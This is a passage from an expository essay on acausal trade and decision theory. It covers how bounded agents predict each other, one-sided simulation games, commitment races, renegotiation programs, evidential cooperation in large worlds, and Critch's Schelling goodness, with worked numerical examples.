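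Demski and Garrabrant mention a possible alternative in which an agent treats exact copies of itself as fully under its control and agents that only resemble it as much less so. They don't know how to work out how quickly the control should fall as the resemblance weakens.

### Learning without seeing the result

Acausal traders can't use forced exploration on each other at all, because each chooses once and never learns what the other did.

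Feedback also matters to logical inductors. Some sequences of sentences are true in long runs and then false in even longer ones, and on these an inductor's average pricing error may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks to zero if an efficient program can work out whether each sentence is true before the inductor has to price the next. Because the answers are logical facts, calculation can supply them without anyone watching the counterpart, but only for programs small enough to run to the end.

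A can therefore study small agents in place of B. Suppose it writes a thousand pairs of agents that play the giving game, each agent limited to 10²⁶ operations. Running them takes at most 2 × 10²⁹ operations, a fifth of A's budget. A can then alter the first member of each pair so that it refuses, let the second predict it again, and see whether the second's choice changes. If the second member gives in 700 pairs when the first gives, and in 200 when the first refuses, the dependence among the small agents is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The calculation never produces 0/0, because A is outside these games and can run both versions.

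To apply the result to itself, A has to decide which change to a small agent corresponds to A choosing differently. If A changes only the last instruction, a counterpart that relies on a rough description may not notice, and A will then underestimate the dependence. If A rewrites the agent's whole way of reasoning, it may overestimate the dependence. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about decision problems in general: swapping one agent for another requires first deciding where the agent ends and the world begins, which is most of the problem.

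The small agents may also behave differently from large ones. By the earlier calculation, agents with 10²⁶ operations can model each other eight levels deep, while B, with 10⁴⁰, can reach 22 levels. B may also know arguments that no small agent could find. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that the dependence of 0.5 carries over to B, and that otherwise there is none, its estimate of the dependence falls to 0.3, and it refuses.

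## Unequal agents and the order of prediction

Two agents can't both simulate each other to the end, but one can fully simulate the other if the other does not simulate it back. Suppose S is a small agent that decides in 10²⁰ operations, and L is a large agent that can use 10³⁰. L can simulate S to the end and have nearly all of its computing power left. S can't simulate L, so it has to choose its policy in a way that takes less computation.

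### One agent settles first

In the giving game, S's policy could be "give if you would give to an agent like me". Written as programs, the two agents are:

- Small agent S: read a short description of L. If L is the kind of agent that predicts my choice and copies it, give. Otherwise refuse.
- Large agent L: run S on that description. If S gives, give. If S refuses, refuse.

S reads the description and L runs S, and both then stop. No regress arises because S's model of L is a general rule about how L responds and contains no copy of S. S therefore needs to know this rule, while L needs to know S in enough detail to run it.

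| | Small agent S | Large agent L |
|---|---|---|
| About the other's existence | that agents like L probably exist | that agents like S probably exist |
| About the other's reasoning | L's rule, and roughly how well L predicts | S's program, and the description of L that S starts from |
| Computing power | enough to judge what kind of agent L is | enough to run S to the end |

S is like the chooser in Newcomb's problem, except that nobody tells S what rule L follows. If some large agents copy S's choice and the rest always refuse, the earlier calculation for deceivers shows that giving is worthwhile for S when more than a third of large agents are copiers.

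Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, L has a stake in the outcome. Once L has run S and found that S gives, L earns 3 by refusing and 2 by copying. Even an evidential decision theorist would then refuse, because L already knows S's choice and L's own choice provides no further evidence of it. So L has to commit to copying before running S, and S has to be able to tell that L has done so.

Suppose S judges correctly with probability t whether L is a copier or a refuser. If L is a copier, S gives with probability t, and L earns 2t on average. If L always refuses, S gives only by mistake, and L earns 3(1 − t) on average. Copying is better for L only if t is above 0.6. S doesn't have to simulate L, but it has to judge L's disposition fairly well from a description it can't get by contacting L.

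### What one-sided simulation achieves

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In one example, Alice can entrust her savings of $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble each earn $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her savings and Bobble takes $150,000. Without simulation, Alice does not entrust her money to the system.

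If Alice can simulate the system for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which it cooperates 93% of the time. She simulates it five times in six and otherwise saves the fee by trusting it without a simulation, which is why it still sometimes defects. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. The paper proves that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation allows an equilibrium like this, in which both players are better off.

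This theorem does not cover the giving game. The simulator in the model always chooses its best reply to what it sees, and the best reply to a gift is to give nothing back. Alice makes money by trusting a cooperative system, but L loses a point by returning a gift. One-sided simulation gives L a correct prediction, but it leads to trade only if L also follows a copying policy.

The simulated agent may also exploit its predictor. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator that learns only the probability that the other player will cooperate. In its version of the trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, so she will trust any robot that cooperates more than five sixths of the time. Bob therefore does best by submitting a robot that cooperates only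 slightly more often than that. Alice's profit then no longer covers the cost of simulating, so she stops simulating, and trust collapses. Simulation helps again if Alice can also trust Bob partially, for a smaller gain and a much smaller possible loss. Bob's robot then has to cooperate about 88% of the time to earn her full trust.

S could do the same to L. If L gives whenever giving leaves it better off than no trade, S needs to give only slightly more than a third of the time. At 34%, S earns 2.66 and L earns 0.02. L can prevent this by giving with the same probability as S. If that probability is p, S earns 3p − p = 2p, so S does best by always giving.

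### Logical time

*Logical time* is an informal name for the order in which computations can use one another's results. A longer computation L can take the result of a shorter computation S as given. S is logically earlier than L even if someone starts S a billion years after L has finished, because S's output doesn't depend on when it runs.

The order is not always strict. S can make a fallible guess about L by studying simpler agents that resemble L. An agent can play a kind of tit for tat in a single game by copying what its counterpart would have done with less time to think.

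Two agents that try to predict each other are each trying to be logically later. Being later is an advantage in a contest like the one between Holmes and Moriarty, but it can be a disadvantage in bargaining, where the later agent has to respond to whatever the earlier one has chosen.

L's prediction comes after S's choice, but its policy of copying S must come before, so that the policy does not depend on what L predicts. An *updateless* agent can do this because it follows the policy that looked best on its original beliefs and does not reconsider after learning which situation it is in. The difficulty is deciding how much to learn before fixing those beliefs.

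### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents may rush this decision. Kokotajlo describes agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to threats that others have already committed to. In Chicken, for instance, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. "First" here refers to what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not literally to clock time.

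In the giving game, S could adopt the policy "give 40% of the time, but only if you always give". L runs S and discovers this. If L accepts, it earns 0.2 on average and S earns 2.6. If L refuses, both get nothing, so L accepts if it picks its best reply. L would have preferred to commit first to the opposite arrangement. If both commit before either has predicted the other, neither condition is met, so both refuse and lose a trade worth 2 to each.

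The longer an agent thinks, the more likely it is to work out what the other has committed to, and then it has to respond. It therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes this pressure worse, because others may be basing their decisions on the agent's thoughts, which rules out bluffing.

Agents that only want to protect themselves can also end up in conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying by different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

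Suppose A and B are dividing 12 units of some resource. A values every unit equally, while B has no use for more than 6. The Nash solution gives each of them 6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 8 and B 4, so each gets two thirds of the most they could want. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky share and B insists on the Nash share, their demands add up to 14 units, and each thinks the other is demanding an unfair share.

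The danger is greatest when commitments are quick to make and slow to check. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. Acausal traders can verify a commitment only by computing it, so they may never finish verifying it.

### Committing without looking

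*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) can take as long as it likes to decide what to demand, provided it commits before it simulates the other agent. By the time it sees a threat, it is already unable to give in, so the threat has no effect.

The post proposes graded punishment to limit the damage when demands overlap. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The extra punishment discourages an agent from demanding 70% in the hope that the other will give in. Without it, the agent would lose nothing by trying.

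Each side therefore loses little when the demands overlap slightly, but the losses grow quickly as the overlap increases. If both sides demand d percent and follow the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3d percent. Demands of 60% leave each side with 20%, and demands of two thirds leave both with nothing.

The author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that won't yield to threats might still gain by yielding to a "rock with an ultimatum", an agent so simple that nothing could change its demand. The agent could limit this exception to rocks that committed without foreseeing the exception. It would then give nobody a reason to become a rock, but anyone who had become one anyway would get what they demanded. Deliberate simplicity might therefore be an advantage after all.

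One reply to the post is that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If agents often turned themselves into rocks to win concessions, others would learn to suspect all rocks and refuse them. The punishment works only if whoever made the earlier decision could foresee the refusal, at least roughly. An agent that makes itself simple to win also has to consider that its counterpart may reason the same way. An evidential decision theorist would treat its own decision to commit early as evidence that its counterpart has done so too.

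An agent also can't easily avoid predicting others, because even thinking about what they are likely to demand is a rough prediction that may influence it. It can refuse to think about them at all, but they can still predict it, and it then has to act on what it already believed.

### Refusing, renegotiating and reconsidering

Another proposed remedy is to accept an unfair demand only some of the time, so that the agent making it gains nothing by doing so. Suppose L regards 2 points each as fair, and S demands the arrangement that would give it 2.6. If L accepts with a probability just below 2/2.6, or about 77%, S expects slightly less than the 2 points it would get from a fair trade. L does not need to have committed first. But the policy only influences S if S foresees it, and otherwise the trade still fails about 23% of the time. The remedy also requires a standard of fairness, and S could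 commit to punishing agents whose standard differs from its own.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes a fallback for when agents' demands conflict. In its example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

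A *renegotiation program* has a default strategy and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. It works as follows:

1. Read the other program and check that it also renegotiates.
2. Work out what the two default strategies would do against each other.
3. If both programs' rules replace that outcome with the same alternative, play the alternative. Otherwise, play the default.

If both rules replace a clash with the third slot, each principal gets 1 instead of 0. Neither has to give up its original demand in advance, so renegotiating need not weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player can always choose a program that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it would get in any *efficient* outcome, without expecting to do worse. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one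 player better off without making the other worse off. One of the assumptions is that nobody punishes a player for being willing to renegotiate.

The guarantee is worth 1 to each player in the scheduling example but nothing in the giving game, because one efficient outcome there is for one agent to give while the other refuses, which leaves the giver with −1. Two renegotiation programs could still agree to replace mutual refusal with mutual giving, but the theorem doesn't ensure that they will. The programs also have to read each other's code. Separated traders would instead have to infer that the other renegotiates and which alternative its rule selects. DiGiovanni adds that agents may never adopt such improvements, or may already have made commitments incompatible with them.

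An agent could also make commitments it can reconsider. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) describes agents that commit early but, when they become aware of a possibility they had never considered, revise their original beliefs and reassess the commitment. This could save an agent from a foolish commitment, but not if its counterpart has already acted on it. A counterpart that foresees the revision may also take the commitment less seriously from the start.

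### A small agent that grows

In a forum discussion of acausal trade, one participant suggested using an agent's early, readable stage to make a commitment that it can carry out later. With some illustrative numbers, the proposal works like this:

1. While S can still run only 10²⁰ operations, it commits to giving later if it finds that M, a medium-sized agent, has given.
2. M, with 10³⁰ operations, runs the small S, discovers the commitment, and gives.
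3. S grows until it can run 10⁴⁰ operations. It then runs M, finds that M gave, and gives too.

Each step uses only the result of an earlier computation, so there is no regress. Both choices depend on a prediction of the other agent, as mutual modeling requires. The earlier argument that each agent would have to take longer than the other doesn't apply, because M needs to simulate only S's commitment, not S's final choice, which comes after M's.

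M still has to trust that S will survive, grow and keep its word. S may have changed a great deal by then, and once it knows that M has given, it gains a point by refusing, as L does after running S. The participant also acknowledged that a small agent can make very bad choices and so should make few commitments.

The same participant raised an objection that applies to any such agreement. Parties in contact can deal in stages, checking what the other has done before they continue, but separated agents cannot. S can compute what M's program would do, but it cannot observe whether M exists or whether the program it ran is really M's.

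### When thinking has a price

So far, computing power has been a limit on what agents can do. Economists also study games in which players can compute more, but doing so reduces their payoff. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Halpern and Pass trace the first approach to work by Abraham Neyman in 1985 and the second to work by Ariel Rubinstein in 1986. They illustrate the second with a game in which a player sees a large number and can say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining earns $1. In standard game theory, the player should compute the answer however large the number is. But if computing reduces the payoff by more than the extra dollar adds, the player should decline.

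In Halpern and Pass's model, each player chooses a program, and the player's payoff depends on both everyone's actions and how much computation the program uses. Such a game may have no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose randomizing reduces a player's payoff more than picking a fixed move does. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move is a better reply than randomizing, but no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium.

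Cooperation can also become stable if using memory lowers a player's payoff. When players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma for a known number of rounds, the standard prediction is that they always defect. Tit for tat needs no memory in this model, because each player receives the other's last move as an input. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which requires keeping count of the rounds. If each round's payoff is worth 90% as much as the one before, defecting in the last of 20 rounds adds only about 0.24 to a player's total payoff. If the memory needed to keep count lowers the payoff by at least that much, tit for tat is an equilibrium. An acausal trader makes only one choice, so it has no last round to count towards.

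Mutual modeling could be undermined if agents lose points for computation. If B reliably copies A's choice, A can avoid that loss by giving without predicting B, which tempts B to refuse, just as Alice's blind trust tempts Bobble. When only the large agent predicts, the small one avoids most of the loss, and the large one still gains from mutual giving if predicting takes away less than 2 points. Halpern and Pass assume that players know how much each program would reduce their payoff and that choosing among programs doesn't reduce it. Their model therefore leaves out what a trader loses by deciding how long to think before it commits.

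### Equal and unequal computing power

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) study how differences in computing power affect whether two AI agents reach a Nash equilibrium. They use "trade" to mean the continual changes of strategy that occur when the agents fail to reach one, as in a market that never settles. Their model is about markets and does not address acausal trade.

Each agent commits to an endless sequence of moves that repeats after a fixed number of rounds. More powerful agents have longer cycles. Li and Deng consider agents whose power grows without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. The agents can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if their cycles always differ slightly in length, but in some games they cannot if the lengths are identical.

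In matching pennies, for example, suppose one player repeats heads-tails and the other repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, every move in the first cycle meets every move in the second exactly once, so each player faces the equivalent of a random mixture of the other's moves. Longer cycles can bring these mixtures as close to equilibrium as the players like. If both cycles have the same length, the same moves meet in every cycle. At least one player then wins no more than half the rounds, and could win all of them by switching to a sequence that beats each of the other's moves.

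Agents may also use less power than they have. Li and Deng show that this rules out equilibrium in matching pennies. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, then whatever sequences the agents choose, one of them could gain at least 1/3 per round by switching to a different sequence.

These results depend on a game in which one agent wants to match the other's move and the other wants to differ. In the giving game, refusing is better in every round whatever the other agent does, so two agents in this model would both end up refusing, whether or not their cycles had the same length.

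## Predicting classes of agents instead of individuals

The small agent S could trade with the large agent L without simulating it, because S could decide using a general rule about how agents like L respond. A trader might go further and predict a class of agents without knowing anything about any particular member. It would use a *coarse-grained model*, which keeps a few features of an agent or class and drops the rest.

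For trade, the model has to include how members' choices depend on A's. Suppose A knows that members give with probability 0.9 if A gives and 0.2 if A refuses. The dependence is the difference, 0.7, which is large enough for A to give. As with a single partner, knowing only that members give 70% of the time would not be enough. The model can leave out the members' bodies, languages and source code, because adding these would not change A's decision.

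The model can also leave out differences between members. Suppose 60% of a class have a dependence of 0.9 on A's choice and the other 40% always refuse. The average dependence is 0.54. A makes one choice and can't aim it at particular members, so it should act as if every member had a dependence of 0.54. Besides the average, A only needs to know what the members value, so that it can produce something they want.

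### Evidence about similar reasoners

The most developed proposal of this kind is *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, or ECL. Oesterheld set it out in 2017 under another name, and Treutlein later gave it a game-theoretic model. (Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject lists work up to 2025 but notes that ECL is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.)

The proposal assumes a universe or multiverse large enough to contain vast numbers of agents who think about problems like this one much as A does. If A thinks the matter through and gives, that is evidence that these agents also give. None of the agents, including A, predicts any other individually, so no agent's model has to contain another's, and the regress between individuals never starts.

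Oesterheld's *Invitation to comment on a draft* explains that an agent X may have reason to help an agent Y even if X is certain that Y can do nothing for X. By helping Y, X makes it more likely that agents in the same position towards X as X is towards Y will help X, and nobody has to check afterwards who helped whom.

A class whose members all want the same thing has nothing to trade, so Treutlein sorts agents into types according to their values and circumstances. Suppose there are two types, X and Y, and that all agents care about what happens everywhere. An X-agent can give up 1 unit of what X-agents value to produce 3 units of what Y-agents value, and a Y-agent can do the reverse. If the whole class gives, an X-agent gains 3 from each Y-agent. It also loses 1 for each X-agent, because the other X-agents are giving up something that it values too. If y is the share of Y-agents, X-agents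 come out ahead when

3y > 1 − y,

which means y must be above 1/4. By the same reasoning, Y-agents come out ahead when y is below 3/4.

Agents may overestimate how common their own type is, since they know themselves best. If agents of both types believe that 80% of the class shares their own type, each expects to gain 0.6 and lose 0.8 per member, so everyone refuses to give. If they all believed the types were equally common, everyone would give. In Treutlein's model, only such beliefs about the other agents determine whether there is anything to gain, and differences between these beliefs reduce the gains from trade.

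### Many weak links

Two strangers playing the giving game need a dependence above 1/3, but members of a large class need far less. Suppose A's class has n other members, half of each type, and A's giving raises each one's probability of giving by δ. A's own gift lowers its payoff by 1, but A can expect nδ extra gifts from the others. Half of these are worth 3 to A and half are worth −1, so they average 1. A should therefore give when nδ > 1. If there are a billion other members, a dependence slightly above one in a billion is enough.

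Oesterheld illustrates this by supposing that 99.99% of agents choose without any connection to our choice. If there are a billion remaining agents, and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

Oesterheld defends multiplying a tiny number by an enormous one in this case. He argues that when many nearly independent agents each become slightly more likely to cooperate, some of them almost certainly will, so A isn't relying on a small chance of a huge prize. But this defense takes the value of δ as given. If A doubts that its choice is evidence about strangers at all, that doubt applies to every member of the class at once, so adding more members doesn't average it out.

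A large class also helps with the problem that Neal's embezzlers faced because of what they knew about their own kind. If A's knowledge of its class is equivalent to k observed cases, Neal's formula gives a dependence of 1/(k + 1). A should then give as long as n is greater than k + 1. If the class has a billion members and A's knowledge is equivalent to a million cases, A's gift is evidence of about 1,000 extra gifts.

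These sums work only if the effects of different agents' gifts add up. Treutlein points out that they do for an agent that cares about total well-being across the multiverse, but not for one that cares about average well-being. An agent that cares only about its own surroundings gains nothing from distant gifts, so it has no reason to join.

### When more detail makes trade harder

A detailed model of other agents can remove the dependence between their choices and one's own that a coarse model would preserve. In one of Oesterheld's thought experiments, twenty people play a game in which each can either add $2 to every other player's payoff or take $5 for themselves. One player writes "cooperate" on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The postal worker there has watched these games for years, can predict the replies almost perfectly, and tells every player what the others will do.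 This player learns that 18 of the other 19 will defect.

The player now gets $2 by cooperating and $7 by defecting. The player's own choice is no longer useful evidence about the others, because the postal worker's forecast is much more reliable. Even if the forecast were that all 19 would cooperate, defecting would pay $43 and cooperating only $38. Every player hears a forecast like this and has the same reason to defect. The information is useful to each player alone but leaves all of them worse off, which Oesterheld sums up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power".

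An updateless agent can safely hear the forecast. If all twenty had committed to cooperating whatever the postal worker said, a forecast of mass defection could not have been self-fulfilling. Agents without such a commitment do better if they know only what kind of reasoners the others are.

### Serving an acausal economy

Critch proposes a different use of coarse-grained models in *acausal normalcy*. He suggests that a civilization should work out what the "acausal economy" as a whole values instead of looking for a particular partner. If it produces those things, many other civilizations have reason to reward it.

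Knowing roughly what many potential partners want can be worth more than knowing exactly what a few want. Suppose a unit of effort can produce either 3 units of a good that 1% of potential partners want, or 1 unit of a good that 60% want. On average, a potential partner gains 0.03 from the first and 0.6 from the second.

The post then describes an acausal *society*, whose members also agree on norms and can refuse to trade with those who break them. Each civilization therefore has some influence over what the whole society tolerates. Critch thinks many of these norms would be about respecting boundaries, which include cell membranes, fences and national borders. For example, a civilization should get another's consent before visiting it or filling its surroundings with copies of itself.

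The reviewer who doubted that proofs are the right model of acausal trade agrees that it is useful to consider the economy as a whole, but is less sure that anyone on Earth can tell what its members value. Perhaps most civilizations hate logarithmic spirals for a reason humans have never come across. There would then be a norm against spirals, and we wouldn't know about it. The reviewer also points out that agents with little to fear from others have less reason to be nice to them.

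### Schelling goodness

Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) suggests a way to work out such norms without contact. It builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people can often coordinate without talking by picking the most obvious option. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but haven't set a place or time, and both know the phone network is down. Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon.

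The essay applies this to moral questions. For a population P and a multiple-choice question Q, the *Schelling answer* is the answer that members of P would most often give if each were asked separately and it were common knowledge that they were all trying to give the most common answer. Critch calls this the *cosmic* Schelling answer if P includes every plausible kind of civilization.

Critch argues that the cosmic Schelling answer to "is stealing good or bad?" is "bad":

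1. A civilization needs stable expectations about who controls which resources, and stealing upsets them. It is easy to imagine a civilization that holds stealing to be bad.
2. It is hard to imagine a working civilization that holds stealing to be good.
3. This asymmetry is simple enough for very different minds to notice.
4. Anyone trying to match the others' answers will expect them to notice it too, so they all settle on "bad".

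The same argument makes "good" the answer for exchanges that benefit both sides. These are verdicts with all else equal, so they allow exceptions.

A trader can recognise a norm without following it. Critch makes this distinction with the example of communities where most people were having premarital sex but would correctly name "premarital sex is bad" as the answer everyone was expected to give. Likewise, A may be right that B would call mutually beneficial trade good, but this doesn't show that B gives, let alone that B's giving depends on A's, since a deceiver could say the same. Schelling goodness can't make agents willing to trade, though it could help willing traders choose the same fixed point.

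Simple arguments can also mislead agents of unequal ability. In another of Critch's examples, 10% of a population answer "good" and 20% answer "bad" for simple reasons, while the other 70% answer "good" for a reason that is hard to follow. A civilization that can't follow the hard reason would wrongly guess "bad".

One commenter asked whether the argument extends to stealing from civilizations with which we have no causal contact. Critch replied that a computation-based notion of causation would eventually make the distinction between causal and acausal cases unimportant. But the argument relies on what helps civilizations survive and grow. A civilization suffers when its members rob each other, but it may not suffer at all from ignoring strangers it can never meet.

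### The regress among many agents

Critch also describes a *participation effect*. If walking to the Eiffel Tower takes effort, people will go only if they are fairly confident of finding others there. A larger group makes the most popular choice easier to predict, so more people go, and expecting this makes everyone more confident still. The effect starts only once people are confident enough.

This brings the regress back. The share of members who give depends on the share they expect to give, which depends on what they think the others expect, and so on. But the prediction is now a single number, so it is much easier to handle.

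Suppose each member of a large class gives if it expects the share of givers to reach its own threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6. If everyone expects a share x between those two values, the share that actually gives is (x − 0.2)/0.4.

| Expected share of givers | Actual share of givers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 or more | 1 |

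An expectation comes true only if it is 0, 1/3 or 1. The middle value is unstable, because each further round of reasoning multiplies any deviation from it by 2.5. If members start by expecting 0.34, their estimates rise to 0.35, 0.375, 0.44, 0.59 and 0.98, and then everyone gives. If they start at 0.33, the estimates fall to 0.325, 0.31, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.01, and then nobody gives.

A member therefore doesn't need to make a precise estimate or know which member has which threshold. One that starts at 0.4 and another that starts at 0.9 both conclude that everyone gives. Two members disagree only if their starting estimates fall on different sides of 1/3. Individual quirks also have little effect on the share of members who give. If each of a million members independently gave with probability 0.6, a prediction that a particular member gives would be wrong 40% of the time, but the share of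 givers would almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of 60%.

Predicting the share still isn't enough for trade. If A were certain that everyone else would give, it would earn more by refusing. A has a reason to give only if its own conclusion is evidence about where the others started. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that the rest of the class started on the same side of 1/3 as it did. Then everyone else gives with probability 0.9 if A gives and 0.1 if A refuses, so the dependence for any partner from the class is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A's only uncertainty about the members is whether they started on the same side as it did, and separated users of reflective oracles face the same problem.

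### Contracts

Agents could also coordinate by all consulting the same small program. A commenter on the forum post *Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes a *contract* as a computation that several agents allow to influence what they do. Agents decide whether to sign based on what kind of computation it is, since they don't yet know what policy it will produce. Once they have signed, it computes a policy for everyone, taking all their situations into account together.

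Suppose a contract K takes 10¹⁵ operations to run, while agents A and B can each run 10³⁰. K contains a short description of agents who can give up 1 unit of value to provide 3 to a partner, but no full model of A or B. Each agent can know K perfectly, and each runs it to the end and takes the action it outputs. They get the same answer because they run the same program, so neither has to simulate its partner or know much about it.

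But A and B first have to find the same contract without communicating. A forum participant who favours the idea suggests that separated agents could find shared contracts among the simple programs that any good reasoner would come across. The participant adds that agents should follow a mixture of many contracts instead of just one. Another objects that agents might race to commit to whichever contract favours them.

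A third participant asked how anyone could know that a "giant messy agent" would follow a contract rather than laugh at those who did. The answer was that the contract requires an understanding only of the class of such agents. For example, it might recommend giving only if enough of them are likely to sign. This brings back the threshold problem, with signing in place of giving, and agents are still tempted to refuse. If a share s of agents sign and then give, and the contract has no way to identify signers, a signer earns 3s − 1 and a non-signer earns 3s. Signing is worthwhile for A only if A's signature is evidence that others sign, and this dependence again has to exceed 1/3.

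### Are there any patterns to find?

All these proposals assume that distant agents fall into classes that we can generalize about. In a forum discussion of Critch's ideas, one participant argued that the deals among all civilizations probably have large-scale patterns. On Earth, concepts such as government, culture and economy let us predict roughly how people will behave without simulating each person. Another participant expected no such patterns across all possible agents, and thought that trading with arbitrary partners would require simulating them perfectly. The first conceded that the best reasons for expecting patterns come from the physics of our universe and might not apply elsewhere.

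Some norms that look universal may depend on local conditions. A commenter on Critch's essay imagined a civilization of countless agents who all serve one central superintelligence. They would routinely shut each other down and take each other's resources, as programmers do with AI agents that have gone off course. The civilization might never consider whether stealing is wrong, or it might even approve of stealing because asking permission wastes time.

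A trader needs only one large class of partners whose dependence on its own choice it can estimate. It doesn't need to trade with arbitrary partners, which would be impossible if prediction required exact simulation, unless one side could settle its choice first. In ECL, the class consists of the agents who reason about this problem as A does, and A can study one member closely by examining itself. It remains unclear how many such agents there are and whether what A finds in itself is typical of them.

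### Too many possible partners

Other commenters on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* doubt that a trader could ever narrow down the possibilities. In the post's example, a distant civilization will donate to your favourite charity if you leave an apple in a certain spot. One commenter replies that civilizations that care where the apple goes might make up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the possibilities or less, and that perhaps half of those would want it kept away from that spot. Another compares the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God for the sake of a possible infinite reward, which ignores rival gods who might reward something else.

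This objection is strong against trades that depend on a peculiar wish, but weaker when many possible partners want the same thing. If A spreads a probability of 60% evenly over 10¹⁰⁰ possible partners, each gets almost none, but the probability that at least one of them exists is still 60%. A doesn't have to find out which one, provided that they all value similar goods and respond similarly.

Rivals in the same class could want opposite things. If half the class gains 3 from A's gift and the other half loses 3, the gift has no net value to the class, so A has to find something less divisive to produce.

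Rivals could also respond in opposite ways, so that some agents give only if A refuses. Oesterheld shows that there is a limit to how much of this a group can contain. If B always does the opposite of A, and C always does the opposite of B, then C always does the same as A. More generally, count giving as 1 and refusing as 0, and let c be the average covariance between the choices of two members. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) The variance of a single choice is at most 1/4, and the variance of the total number of givers among n members can't be negative. So

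n/4 + n(n − 1)c ≥ 0, which gives c ≥ −1/(4(n − 1)).

In a group of 1,001 agents, an average member's covariances with the others therefore add up to at least −1/4 but can reach 250. Negative dependence can't accumulate across a group the way positive dependence can. But the bound applies to the average member, and Oesterheld acknowledges that the argument depends on how A's uncertainty about these covariances is distributed.

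### Which class does an agent belong to?

Agent A belongs to many classes, such as evidential decision theorists, products of evolution, and agents with a certain amount of computing power. Its choice may be strong evidence about one class and no evidence about another, so it seems A could get whatever answer it liked by choosing the class.

Oesterheld replies that the reasons for a choice determine which agents the choice is evidence about. If Anna bandages her injured right arm, we learn that Bob would probably bandage his injured left arm, not that he would bandage his right arm or hers. If an agent gives because of an argument about similar reasoners, it learns nothing from that choice about agents who have never heard the argument or who reject it.

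This rules out some convenient classes but doesn't show how to find the right one. Oesterheld compares the problem to one in the philosopher Immanuel Kant's test of morality, which requires identifying the maxim behind an action. Nobody knows how to do that precisely. Oesterheld thinks the question about dependence, unlike the one about maxims, does have an answer, although finding it may require a complete theory of reasoning and decision.

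Agents looking for a Schelling point also have to choose a population. A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of their life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, not the Eiffel Tower. The commenter also asked Google's Gemini, which chose the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French. Critch suggests starting from one's own idea of a general population, asking what populations its members would consider general, and averaging those. Repeating this might lead to a fixed point, but separated agents would still need a reason to think their different starting points led to the same one.

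Even agents in the same class have to agree on how much weight to give each other's goals. Suppose agent 1 can produce either 4 units of what X-agents value or 3 of what Y-agents value, while agent 2 can produce either 3 units for X-agents or 4 for Y-agents. If both weigh the two goals equally, agent 1 produces for X-agents and agent 2 for Y-agents, and each type gets 4 units. If agent 1 counts Y's goals double out of generosity, and agent 2 does the same for X's, each type gets only 3. Treutlein proves that cooperators must all use the same weights to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

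Oesterheld proposed putting everyone's goals on a common scale and adding them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than they would be without cooperation, and suggests that strangers might converge on the Nash bargaining solution instead. But under that solution, a group of members could sometimes all do better by breaking away and cooperating only with each other. If several groups have this option, the members also have to predict which class will survive.

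### Defectors who fit the description

A coarse-grained model may include agents who reason just as A does but refuse to cooperate at the last step. Oesterheld considers a player called Dennis, who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The others have no reason to adopt this rule, but each has the same reason as Dennis to want an exception for itself. If Dennis defects for this reason, his defection is evidence that the others make exceptions for themselves too. So for agents who reason alike, the last step is part of the reasoning they share.

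This doesn't apply to defectors who only look similar. But when A gains from the gifts of a whole class, it can tolerate a far larger share of such defectors than the two-thirds limit with a single partner, because it loses only 1 however many of them benefit from its gift. In Oesterheld's example of this, 99.99% of agents don't respond at all.

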